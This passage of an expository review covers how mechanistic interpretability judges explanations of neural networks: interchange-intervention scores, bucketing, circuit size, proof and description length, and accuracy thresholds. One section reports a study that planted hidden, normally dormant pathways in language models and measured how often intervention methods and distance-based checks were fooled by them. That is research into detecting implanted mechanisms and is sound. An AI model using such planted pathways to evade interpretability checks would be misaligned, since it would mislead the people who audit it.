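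Finding the largest fully joined group in a large graph is computationally hard, and a few stray failures can break up a good group. The researchers therefore accept a density of 98%. Starting from each of the ten best-connected inputs, they keep adding whichever input leaves the density highest, until any addition would take it below 98%. The largest group becomes a "bucket". They remove it and can search again among the remaining inputs. They then train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, to check that the buckets aren't just an accident of the sample. The method is similar to the 2020 BERT study's search for subsets with perfect agreement, but it tolerates some failures.

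The first test used GPT-2 small, trained to answer a logic question about six symbols. The answer is (o₁∧o₂)∨o₃, where each o is a comparison between two of the symbols. The researchers deliberately began with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a near-perfect alignment late in the computation and an imperfect one earlier, with an IIA of about 78%. Grouping the inputs by the results of swaps at the earlier site produced two groups, split by whether o₁∧o₂ was true. IIA was high for swaps within each group and low for swaps between the groups.

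This happens because the earlier site stores only o₃. When o₁∧o₂ is false, o₃ is the answer, so a site that stores o₃ looks like one that stores the answer. This explanation roughly fits the numbers. If each comparison is true half the time, base and source fall in the same group for 10 of every 16 pairs, and those swaps all succeed. The other six succeed half the time, so 13 of 16 swaps, or 81%, succeed overall.

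But the high score in the second group is uninformative. Whenever o₁∧o₂ is true, the answer is "true", so no swap within that group should change the answer, and a site with no effect would score equally well. In the constructed network, the four inputs with C = 1 form a similar group. They are all joined to one another because no swap between them can fail. Each group's score therefore needs a floor for comparison, as the overall score does.

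The researchers next made o₁∧o₂ a variable of its own and repeated the procedure, which split it into o₁ and o₂. They concluded that the network computes (o₁∧o₂)∨o₃ rather than (o₁∨o₃)∧(o₂∨o₃), which gives the same answer on every input. Using a poor score to find a better algorithm, as they did here, is arguably the most valuable use of the method.

Each prompt in the second test contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about who filled one of the containers. The proposed algorithm stores the position of the relevant statement and looks up the name there. In Gemma 2 2B, the graph for 512 prompts had a density of only 24%. The good bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, while questions about the middle six made up most of the remaining prompts. When a classifier assigned new prompts to the good bucket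 by position alone, IIA in that bucket was 90% and density was 81%. With a classifier that used features of the model's activations, they were 98% and 97%.

These scores are informative because a swap between two positions should produce a different name. If the four good positions are equally common, a swap with no effect would succeed only about a quarter of the time. The result also matches *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which found that the position signal blurs for middle statements. Language models then rely more on two other mechanisms, one finding the name through the container and the other pointing to the name directly.

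In the third test, the researchers looked for a subspace in Llama 3.1 8B that stores the language people speak in a city, separately from the city's country, continent and other attributes. IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%, and the graph's density was about 10%. Bucketing produced one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. They conclude that the subspace preserves coarse differences between languages but loses the detail needed to swap one language for another.

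The 98% score is weaker evidence than it looks, because swapping one English-speaking city for another shouldn't change the language. A subspace with no effect on language would also score close to 100% in that group. The classifier predicted the buckets with 90% accuracy from features of the whole layer, which shows that the layer contains information about the language but not that the subspace does.

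A partition also changes the argument about minimal and complete explanations. In the second test, someone who wants a minimal explanation can accept the position algorithm for four positions and say so. Someone who wants a complete one can point to the six positions where other mechanisms matter. They still disagree, but about a specific set of inputs instead of a percentage. (They could also use a different algorithm for each group, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) suggests.)

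### Activations that no input produces

A swap can put a network in a state that no input produces. In the constructed network, the output unit depends only on U and C, which are never both 1 on an ordinary run because C switches U off. Swapping U from the source 1, 1, 0 into a base with C = 1 makes them both 1. The output is then 1, as the algorithm predicts, so four of the 60 agreements come from a state that never occurs without a swap. The four failures leave U and C both at 0, which does occur on ordinary runs.

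In the "p and q" network, by contrast, all six failed swaps create states that no input could produce. Geiger and colleagues point this out for one of them, and the result for the other five follows from the same arithmetic.

Interventions often produce activations outside a network's ordinary distribution. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's ordinary activations fill a circle. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point well outside the circle. They prove that swapping coordinates eventually produces a point outside any shape except a box lined up with the axes. They also found such activations with three widely used methods, including the version of DAS that Wu and colleagues applied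 to Alpaca.

This can be harmless, for instance if later layers ignore the unusual part. But it can also switch on a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues warned about. Grant and colleagues construct a network that answers "A" if any of three units is on, and "B" otherwise. Ordinary "A" inputs turn on the first or second unit but never the third. To turn a "B" into an "A", they add the average difference between the two kinds of activation. This changes the answer for one of the two "B" inputs, but only because it turns on the third unit. A researcher who looked only at the answer would wrongly think the intervention had confirmed how the network recognises an "A".

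Measuring how often this happens requires knowing which successes are genuine. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made this possible by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them.

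Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that pushed individual units outside their usual range. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", and 81–100% of DAS's successes on it came mostly from the planted pathways. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from almost none in GPT-2 to as much as 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Training a search to produce the right answer evidently doesn't steer it toward the mechanism the network normally uses.

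One safeguard is to measure how far the swapped activations are from ordinary ones, but this can fail. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags activations too far from the average. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked that its interventions changed the direction and size of activations no more than ordinary variation does. On the pronoun task, however, distance from the nearest ordinary activations was worse than chance at picking out the planted pathways, because interventions that used those pathways tended to produce activations closer to ordinary ones than genuine successes did.

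Liu and Chen's own test repeats the intervention while holding units later in the network within the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. The test worked well when a pathway pushed individual units out of range, but it was much less reliable when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

The results for four unmodified models are more reassuring, since at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on units outside their usual range. The exception was a version of DAS that the researchers had barred from using the directions where they expected the real signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on the verb task depended on such units. The same check caught 80–94% of the planted pathways with out-of-range units but at most 2.6% of those with unusual combinations, so the low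 figures don't rule out pathways of the second kind in unmodified models.

Agreement that depends on a hidden pathway can be evidence that we can control the network, but not evidence of how it normally reaches its answers. The same distinction applies to failures. The six failures in the "p and q" network refute the claim that the algorithm predicts the effect of every swap, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary runs. We can't discount the four failures in the constructed network in the same way.

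Hidden pathways therefore raise the same dispute between minimal and complete explanations as GPT-2's backup heads.

### Comparing a learned swap with a swap of the whole state

A trained alignment can exaggerate what a place in the network does even when the swap doesn't create an obviously unnatural state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared DAS with the simplest possible swap, which copies all the activations at a place from source to base without any training. In one example, a small language model judged a film from a review. Copying all the activations at one verb, partway through the network, moved the model's preference between two answers 9% as far as replacing the whole input did. Copying only the direction that DAS had found there moved it 86% as far.

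Replacing part of a state can have more effect than replacing all of it, because the rest of the state can have an opposing effect. At the last state before the output, replacing the DAS direction moved the preference 2.98 times as far as replacing the input did, while replacing the whole state moved it exactly as far as replacing the input. So, to a first approximation, the rest of the state moved the preference back by 1.98 times that distance. DAS selects such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

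The DAS swap had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state swap at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested in six small models. IIA reflected this difference at only some of those places. At 8,800 of them, the DAS swap also produced the source's answer significantly more often (typically 33% of the time against 16%). At another 322, both swaps got every pair right, so their IIA scores were equal even though their effects differed.

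One recommendation is to report the effect of the whole-state swap beside that of every learned swap, and not to count a learned effect as evidence that the network uses a location if the whole-state swap has no effect there. This is a good rule when the algorithm predicts the source's own answer, but it doesn't work when a swap should change one variable and leave the others alone, because copying the whole state changes all of them.

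### Signs that a score misleads

Most of these problems leave traces in the results of individual swaps, so researchers should publish those results along with the average.

| Possible problem | How it shows in the data |
| --- | --- |
| Most swaps shouldn't change the answer | The score is close to that of a unit with no effect, and drops on pairs with a predicted change |
| The swap pushes every answer the same way | Swaps towards one answer nearly always succeed, and swaps towards the others nearly always fail |
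| The test inputs leave out a difficult case | Some combination of input features never occurs in a source, or never in a base |
| Failures cluster on certain inputs | Scores for individual sources or bases range from near 0% to 100% |
| A perfect bucket is empty | Every input in the bucket has the same predicted answer |
| Successes depend on a hidden pathway | They disappear when later units stay within their ordinary range, though this can miss unusual combinations |
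| Training has created the effect | The learned swap moves the answer further than copying the whole state does |
| The alignment has learned a shortcut | The score collapses on reworded prompts, or the search scores as well on an untrained network |

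## Weighing simplicity against accuracy

An explanation can reach an IIA of 100% by leaving out all of the network's internal structure or by copying all of it. The constructed network has one hidden unit, U = A∧B∧¬C, and outputs U∨C. An explanation with no internal variables computes (A∧B)∨C directly from the inputs. Since it has nothing to swap, it can be tested only on its ordinary outputs, which are correct for all eight inputs. A copy of the network also passes every test, because the two models are identical.

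In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Fabio Zennaro, Paolo Turrini and Theodoros Damoulas define a measure of error for causal models in general. They show that the error is zero both when the simpler model is identical to the detailed one and when it is so coarse that it carries no information. Between these extremes, simplifying a model further can raise or lower the error.

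A high accuracy score does not rule out either kind of trivial model, so a graded score is not enough to connect minimal explanations with complete ones, and researchers need a second measure. The score would be enough if accuracy fell steadily as they removed detail, because they could then agree on an acceptable error and remove detail until they reached it.

### Four explanations of one hidden unit

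The simple algorithm for the constructed network has P = A∧B and scores 93.75%. There are two easy ways to raise that to 100%. The first is to add ¬C to the rule. P then equals U on every input, and all 64 swaps succeed. Because the network has only one hidden unit, this also makes the algorithm a copy of the network, though a similar repair in a larger network could leave the algorithm far smaller than the network. The second is to keep P = A∧B and withdraw the claim about the input 1, 1, 1. All 49 swaps among the other seven inputs succeed.

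| Explanation | IIA | Inputs covered | Variables in P's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No internal variable | 100% | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| P = A∧B | 93.75% | 8 of 8 | 2 |
| P = A∧B, except on 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 7 of 8 | 2 |
| P = A∧B∧¬C | 100% | 8 of 8 | 3 |

If we compare only accuracy and coverage, the rule with ¬C is best, because its extra term carries no penalty. If we compare only accuracy and rule length, the empty explanation is best, because it is perfectly accurate and the shortest. Each row has an advantage only when we use all three columns.

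Even then, the total for the row with the exception depends on how we count. Stating the exception uses A, B and C again, which brings the total to five. The rule with ¬C is then shorter, and it also covers more inputs and is just as accurate.

### Claiming fewer inputs

Theodora-Mara Pîslar, Sara Magliacane and Atticus Geiger turned the idea of withdrawing claims into a measure in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The strength of an explanation is the share of inputs it assigns to an algorithm with inner structure, and all other inputs go to a trivial model. The explanation with the exception in the table above has a strength of 87.5%.

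If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm could be mostly right or completely misleading. In one study of how to interpret such partial scores, researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it got all 1,000 possible sums right. They then tested seven algorithms with one internal variable each. Three store one of the numbers, three store the sum of two, and one stores the total. The last is their trivial model, since a variable that holds the answer reveals no intermediate step.

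Pîslar and colleagues used DAS to look for each variable in all 12 layers. Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the total. In between, the algorithms that store X + Y and Z fitted better than the other non-trivial ones, but imperfectly. The trivial model scored 100% in every layer. They concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs within one layer, so they looked for a combination of algorithms, each covering its own group of inputs.

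Their procedure resembles bucketing, except that it divides the inputs among several algorithms and gives a pair half credit if only one of its two swaps succeeds. For each algorithm, they rank the inputs by how well each one scores when paired with all the others, then add them to a group in that order as long as the group's average stays at or above a required accuracy. They keep the algorithm with the largest group and repeat with the remaining inputs until no algorithm can take any more. They assign any inputs still left to the trivial model.

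In the constructed network, the input 1, 1, 1 comes last in the ranking. If we require 95% or 100%, the procedure stops after seven inputs. If we require 90%, it takes all eight, with an average of 92.9%. (This is slightly below the IIA of 93.75% because the procedure leaves out swaps of an input with itself.)

For addition, the researchers used layer 7. When they required an accuracy of 90% or more, combinations such as "X + Y for some inputs, X alone for others" covered more inputs than either algorithm alone. At 80%, combining the algorithms made no difference.

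The second task was to evaluate logical formulas such as ¬(¬X ∧ Y). Each formula has two truth values, an "and" or an "or", and three places for an optional "not", which makes 64 inputs. GPT-2 small learned this task perfectly too. It might work outwards from the innermost step, or it might first move the outer "not" inside the brackets, which turns the example into X ∨ ¬Y. The researchers tested algorithms that each store one quantity from one of these two methods.

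At 100% accuracy in layer 10, no single algorithm covered more than half the inputs. Combining an algorithm that stores X′ (the value of X after applying any "not" directly in front of it) with one that stores either X or that "not" covered 75%. The best combination covered 88%. It stored that "not" for some inputs and, for others, the value of X after applying both that "not" and the one outside the brackets. At 80% accuracy, each algorithm covered every input by itself.

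These results are less impressive than they look, because a subspace with no effect on the answer could also do well here, as it could with the English-speaking cities. X′ doesn't matter for half of the 64 inputs (for example, if the other side of an "and" is false, the result is false whatever X′ is), so a subspace with no effect scores 100% on those 32. In 16 of the other 32, X has a "not" in front of it, so swapping that "not" among those 16 shouldn't change anything either. Two subspaces with no effect, one for each group, could therefore cover 75% of the inputs. Pîslar and colleagues trained their subspaces to have an effect, so their result may well be genuine, but only the 88% coverage is more than such a pair could reach. The 80% accuracy at full coverage isn't much better than the roughly 75% that a subspace with no effect gets across all swaps of X′.

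Addition is a more demanding test because a useless subspace could cover only 10% of the sums at 100% accuracy. This is because all the inputs in its group would have to share the same stored value.

Strength also overstates how much of the network's behaviour the tests check, because the procedure ignores swaps between groups. If one algorithm covers half of the inputs and another covers a quarter, the strength is 75%, but only about 31% of all swaps fall within a group. Strength excludes only one kind of trivial model, and it does not exclude an exact copy of the network, which covers every input with perfect accuracy.

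### Keeping the circuit small

Circuit researchers have usually worried more about copying too much. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that compares methods of finding circuits by accuracy and size together. They measure how strongly a model prefers the right answer to the answer for a contrasting input, and call this m. The faithfulness of a circuit C is then:

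f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

This is again a rescaling, in which f = 1 for the whole network, N, and f = 0 for the network with every component knocked out, ∅.

Most methods give each connection an importance score and keep the connections above a cut-off. To stop the choice of cut-off from affecting the comparison, Mueller and colleagues test each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections. They plot faithfulness against size and report two areas. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better, and CMD is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so zero is best:

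CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here k is the proportion of connections in the circuit and runs from 0 to 1.

The two areas can rank methods differently because CPR rewards finding the components that help the network get the right answer, while CMD rewards matching the network, including any components that push it towards a wrong answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which used both, therefore suggests CMD for explaining a whole algorithm. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying harmful components as important, because including them in its small circuits lowers f and worsens CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) nevertheless reports only CMD for the circuits it finds in Llama 3.1.

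The unit used to measure a circuit's size also matters. Mueller and colleagues count connections, so including a whole component adds all of its outgoing connections to the circuit's size. On the "Mary" and "John" task in GPT-2 small, one type of method had a CMD of 0.03 when it selected individual connections and 0.27 when it selected whole components, compared with 0.75 for random selection. If they had counted components instead, circuits made of whole components would presumably have looked better.

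The areas also give equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size. Circuits with more than a fifth of the connections make up 80% of the range, though few people would call them minimal. Mueller and colleagues designed the areas for comparing methods, and this weighting is acceptable for that purpose, but it doesn't help anyone choose a circuit.

Circuit size can favour an explanation that IIA marks down. The constructed network has five connections: three into U and two into the output. If we cut the one from C to U and give U a constant 0 instead, U becomes A∧B and all eight answers are still right. By size and ordinary answers, the circuit with four connections is better than the whole network. By IIA, the matching algorithm is worse than the one with ¬C. (If we gave U the value of C from another input, as the benchmark does, some answers would change and the smaller circuit would lose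 its perfect score.)

### The length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a network to prove a minimum for its accuracy. In their approach, a better explanation allows a shorter proof, a higher proven minimum, or both. They measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations the proof needs.

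The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They examined one and found that it attends far more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. The others worked in much the same way. The researchers then wrote 102 kinds of proof that rely on this explanation to different degrees. The table shows four of these kinds, with accuracies averaged over the 151 networks.

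| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the network on every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Split the network into three pathways and check far fewer cases | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Also approximate the attention calculation by a simpler one | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers someone would still have to supply to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right. Splitting the network into pathways makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. The next step shortens the proof only about sixteenfold and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points.

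The longest proof treats the network as a black box. Proof length therefore penalises an explanation with no inner structure, whereas counting the variables in a rule rewards such an explanation. A blank proof is the shortest, but it guarantees only that accuracy is at least zero.

A low proven accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong, because the researchers have to assume the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out. When they approximated several matrices that the network multiplies together, the possible errors compounded to a total orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors stay small in practice. Still, among some proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful approximations guaranteed higher accuracy.

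Ayonrinde and Jaburi considered these proofs a promising way to judge explanations and cited two follow-up studies from 2024 and 2025. But in 2025, nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger networks.

### The length of a description

Another option is to count the bits needed to write down an explanation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes that explanations should aim for shorter descriptions, and uses measures of faithfulness and complexity as practical substitutes for description length.

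A description with fewer parts can take more bits to write down. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations with 10 active features out of 1,000, and another uses 8 out of a million. Picking one feature from 1,000 takes about 10 bits and picking one from a million takes about 20, so the descriptions need roughly 100 and 160 bits, before we count the features' strengths or the lists of features themselves. Researchers who count only active features therefore have a reason to keep splitting features into more specialised ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring description length instead avoids unwanted splitting and gives a principled way to choose the number of features.

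Measuring in bits also puts complexity and error on the same scale, because we can count the bits needed to list an explanation's errors. With P = A∧B, one swap in 16 fails, and recording which ones fail takes about 0.34 bits per swap, or 22 bits for all 64. Adding ¬C to the rule should take only a few bits and makes the list unnecessary, so the longer rule gives the shorter total. If we had made only ten swaps, the list would take about three bits, and the simple rule might give the shorter total. The list of errors grows with the number of tests while the rule stays the same length, so the more tests we run, the more bits we save by using a more complete rule.

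The choice of what to describe also matters. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) ask whether researchers should shorten the description of a network's activations, its parameters or its computation, and they know of no general measure of how simple a computation is. Their method splits the weights of a small language model into components. It aims for few components to be necessary on any one input, and for each component to involve as little machinery as possible. They need the second aim because a single component containing the whole network would satisfy the first.

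A short description isn't necessarily helpful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat explanations as a kind of compression but point out that compressing a file doesn't obviously make it easier to understand.

### How much detail survives

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas weigh error against information loss. To measure error, they compare the two models' results in the simpler model's terms, as usual. To measure information loss, they translate the simpler model's result back into the detailed variables and compare the results there. A model that carries no information does badly on this second measure because nobody can recover the details from it, while a copy of the detailed model loses nothing.

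The information loss is never smaller than the error, so a low loss guarantees a low error, but the model with the lowest error may not have the lowest loss. The researchers showed this with a simulated medical model that links smoking to several conditions and to car accidents, and a simpler model that links smoking only to an index of health. They made one version of the simpler model by minimising error and another by minimising information loss.

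| Probability with smoking set to 1 | Lowest error | Lowest information loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health index is 1, in the detailed model | 80% | 68% |
| Health index is 1, in the simpler model | 80% | 80% |
| Car accident, predicted with the simpler model's help | 34% | 68% |

The first row differs between the versions because each translates the detailed variables into the index differently. In the detailed model, the probability of an accident is 77%. The version with the lowest error is therefore better for someone who needs only the health index, and the other for someone who has to calculate something else from it.

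*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, comes closest to providing a scale that runs from minimal to complete. They define an algorithm's "interpretive compression" as the largest distance between any two circuits that implement it. Under a fixed alignment, only one circuit implements an exact copy, so a copy's compression is zero. Any circuit with the right outputs implements an algorithm with no inner structure, so that algorithm has the highest possible compression. However, the measure depends on which alignments are permitted. If researchers allow every possible map, even algorithms with much inner structure can have the highest compression, for the same reason as in Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

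| Second measure | Better when | No inner structure | Copy of the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength | It covers more inputs | Worst | Best |
| Circuit size | It has fewer connections | Excluded, since an empty circuit has f = 0 | Worst |
| Proof length | It allows a shorter proof | Worst | Worst |
| Description length | It takes fewer bits | Good, if the task is simple | Poor |
| Information loss | More detail is recoverable | Worst | Best |

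Choosing one of these measures means taking a position on minimal versus complete explanations. Circuit size penalizes an explanation for including too much, and so does description length unless the extra detail saves more bits than it takes to describe, but strength and information loss never do.

### The frontier of best trade-offs

Researchers can discard an explanation if another does at least as well on every chosen measure and better on at least one. The remaining explanations form the Pareto frontier. For example, *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) describes an abstraction with zero error and an information loss of about 0.44, and another with zero error and a loss of about 0.24. Researchers using these two measures can discard the first, however they weigh error against information loss.

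What a frontier excludes depends largely on which measures are used, though. On accuracy and strength, Pîslar and colleagues' combinations beat the single algorithms they contain. But a combination needs two algorithms and a record of which inputs belong to each. Marking each of the 64 logical formulas as belonging to one algorithm, the other or neither takes about 101 bits. If we count those bits, the single algorithms are back on the frontier. A short rule for assigning inputs, like the one based on position that came out of bucketing, would take far fewer bits.

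The same thing happens with the proofs, because with enough measures almost every explanation is best at something. By the rounded figures, the proof with the simplified attention calculation is longer than the one above it in the table and guarantees less, so it is off the frontier. But it leaves only about half as many dimensions unexplained, so anyone who counts those would keep it.

A frontier also includes only the explanations that somebody has tried. Pîslar and colleagues add inputs in a fixed order, so they may miss a larger group that would work. A better search, a new algorithm or a different alignment could produce explanations that beat those now on the frontier.

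Suppose we judge explanations of the constructed network by accuracy, coverage and rule length, counting the exception as part of the rule. Both sides of the dispute can then drop the explanation with the exception, while the other three stay on the frontier. Someone who wants a minimal explanation can choose P = A∧B, and someone who wants a complete one can add ¬C. The frontier shows that adding ¬C raises accuracy by 6.25 percentage points, but whether that justifies the longer rule depends on how much accuracy is enough. The explanation with no internal variable stays on the frontier because nothing else is as short, so researchers who want to exclude it also have to set a minimum for coverage.

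## Deciding how much accuracy is enough

Researchers usually choose a round number as their accuracy threshold. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* required 80%, 90%, 95% or 100%, and the bucketing method accepted groups of inputs at 98%. These choices are fine for comparing methods, but someone deciding whether to accept a particular explanation needs a reason for the number. For example, knowing that P = A∧B matches the constructed network on 60 of 64 swaps, and that one more term would fix the other four, doesn't tell us whether 60 is enough.

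A reason might come from statistics, from success at prediction, from the purpose of the explanation or from the cost of its errors.

### What statistics can certify

A score from a sample of swaps is an estimate. If 95 of 100 random swaps succeed, the rate over all possible swaps could easily be 90% or 98%. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes how to calculate a guaranteed lower limit for the true rate. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and how often each occurs, because the true rate is an average over those cases.

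If the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance, a standard inequality gives the number needed:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here n is the number of tests, ε is the margin of error on either side, and δ is the accepted risk that the true rate lies outside the margin. With δ at 5%, a margin of five percentage points requires 738 tests, and a margin of one point requires 18,445.

Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when they look good. This breaks the guarantee, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. One remedy is to divide δ among all the possible stopping points. If δ is 5%, the interval after the first test gets about 3%, the second gets about 0.8%, and the shares shrink fast enough that they never add up to more than 5%. The intervals are wider, but the researcher can stop as soon as the lower limit reaches the target.

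Another method usually needs far fewer tests. For each possible value of the true rate, the researcher imagines a gambler who starts with one coin and bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins, so the researcher rules out any value for which the gambler reaches 20. When nearly every swap succeeds, this quickly rules out the low values.

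Asiaee tried both methods on simplified versions of a small network that reads handwritten digits. One version kept the 256 units, out of 512 in a layer, whose activations varied most. When each kept unit had a one in ten chance of being swapped, the simplified and original networks agreed about 99% of the time. The betting method took 64 tests to certify at least 90% agreement and 252 to certify 95%, compared with 1,141 and 6,888 for the first method. When the chance of swapping each unit rose to one in two, agreement fell to 69%, and none of the simplified versions came near 90%. The same simplification can therefore pass or fail a 90% threshold, depending on how many units a typical test swaps.

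Asiaee also evaluated circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for the "Mary" and "John" task in GPT-2 small. Copying a circuit's activations from a normal prompt into a run on a corrupted one restored between 95.9% and 97.2% of the model's preference for the right name, and every circuit passed thresholds of 90% and 95%. At a threshold of 96.5%, the largest circuit would still pass because its lower limit was 96.6%, but the three-head circuit would fail because its estimate was only 96.4%. Researchers could therefore get a valid certificate for the circuit size they prefer by choosing 95% for a small circuit or 96.5% for a fuller one.

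Statistical certification can't show which of them is right, because it takes the threshold as an input. Asiaee uses 90%, 95% and 99% as targets and points out that a certificate doesn't guarantee that the score measures the right thing. We ran all 64 swaps on the constructed network, so we know the score is exactly 93.75%, but we still don't know whether that is enough.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

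People want accurate explanations partly so they can predict what a network will do in unfamiliar conditions. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether known internal variables help with this. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tried to predict whether each of its answers would be right. The five tasks included the "Mary" and "John" sentences, the price comparison from the Alpaca study and multiple-choice exam questions. They made two altered versions of each task, for example by adding typing errors or switching to another language. These changes lowered the model's accuracy without changing what the right answer depended on.

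The researchers' best method uses interchange interventions. In the "Mary" and "John" task, the algorithm's variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. To assess a new prompt, they take the activations that hold this variable on that prompt and swap them into several ordinary prompts whose answers they have already checked. If the model then gives the names that the algorithm predicts, it probably computed the variable properly on the new prompt, so its answer there is probably right.

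Each method's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gets 0.5. Changing the language of the names lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. The swaps scored 0.997 at picking out the right answers, while the model's own confidence scored at most 0.77. In the price task, a classifier trained on activations at the end of the prompt scored 0.96 on ordinary prompts but only 0.63 after a change of currency, compared with 0.86 for the swaps after the same change. The swaps were the best method in eight of the ten altered settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. The model's confidence did better than the swaps on longer prompts in an instruction-following task (0.93 against 0.86).

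These results are good evidence that a variable found by interchange interventions can help predict behaviour beyond the original test. Huang and colleagues also compared many candidate locations for the variables. Locations with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but the improvement stopped once IIA was close to 100%. Some locations in early layers had high IIA but still predicted poorly, probably because the model computes those variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

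So prediction gives us reason to reject low IIA scores and not to insist on the last fraction of a percent, but it doesn't settle which score in between is enough. The researchers suggest using prediction to choose between two locations with similar IIA, which seems sensible. But prediction needs a threshold too. Their score measures only how well a method ranks answers, so anyone who wants to act on the ranking must decide how far down it to trust the answers. A stricter cut-off rejects more right answers but accepts fewer wrong ones, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse.

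### What the explanation is for

Philosophers call the problem of giving neither too much detail nor too little the Goldilocks problem. David Kinney proposes judging detail by how much the information is worth to the person who receives it. On his account, an explanation has the right amount of detail for you if it contains everything you would pay to know and nothing else.

Kinney compares two explanations of why a man called Jones developed lung cancer: that he smoked, and that he smoked a particular number of cigarettes. He asks what the number would be worth to a life-insurance agent who doesn't know Jones and is deciding whether to sell him a policy. If the agent never insures smokers, the number can't change her decision, so the shorter explanation is better for her. If she would insure some light smokers, the number is worth paying for, and the longer explanation is better. How much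 she should pay depends on how she thinks smoking affects the risk of cancer, and on how bad it would be to insure somebody who then falls ill.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take a similar view of neural networks. They reject the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Which level of description matters most depends largely on the researchers' goals, and a division that helps to control a model's output may not be the best one for detecting deception. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker has argued more generally that we should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, not just how closely it resembles what it represents.

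A purpose can justify leaving out true and relevant detail, which neither statistics nor prediction can do alone. But an explanation's usefulness isn't evidence that it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People would trust the answers with sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

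We would accept this system if we judged it by how much it helped its users, but we would soon find out that it was a sham if we deleted the highlighted words and checked whether the answers changed. We can therefore use an explanation's purpose to decide how high a score to require, as long as the score comes from interventions on the network.

### The cost of a mismatch

To choose an accuracy threshold for a given purpose, we have to judge how serious mistakes would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that every scientist who accepts a hypothesis makes such a judgment, knowingly or not. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so the scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We need to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that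 a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists required, before the first nuclear explosion, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Heather Douglas, who revived this argument in the 2000s, qualified it by saying that the consequences of an error can affect how much evidence we ask for but aren't evidence themselves. If a mismatch between an algorithm and a network would be disastrous, we have reason to require a higher score, but we can't infer from this whether the actual score is high or low.

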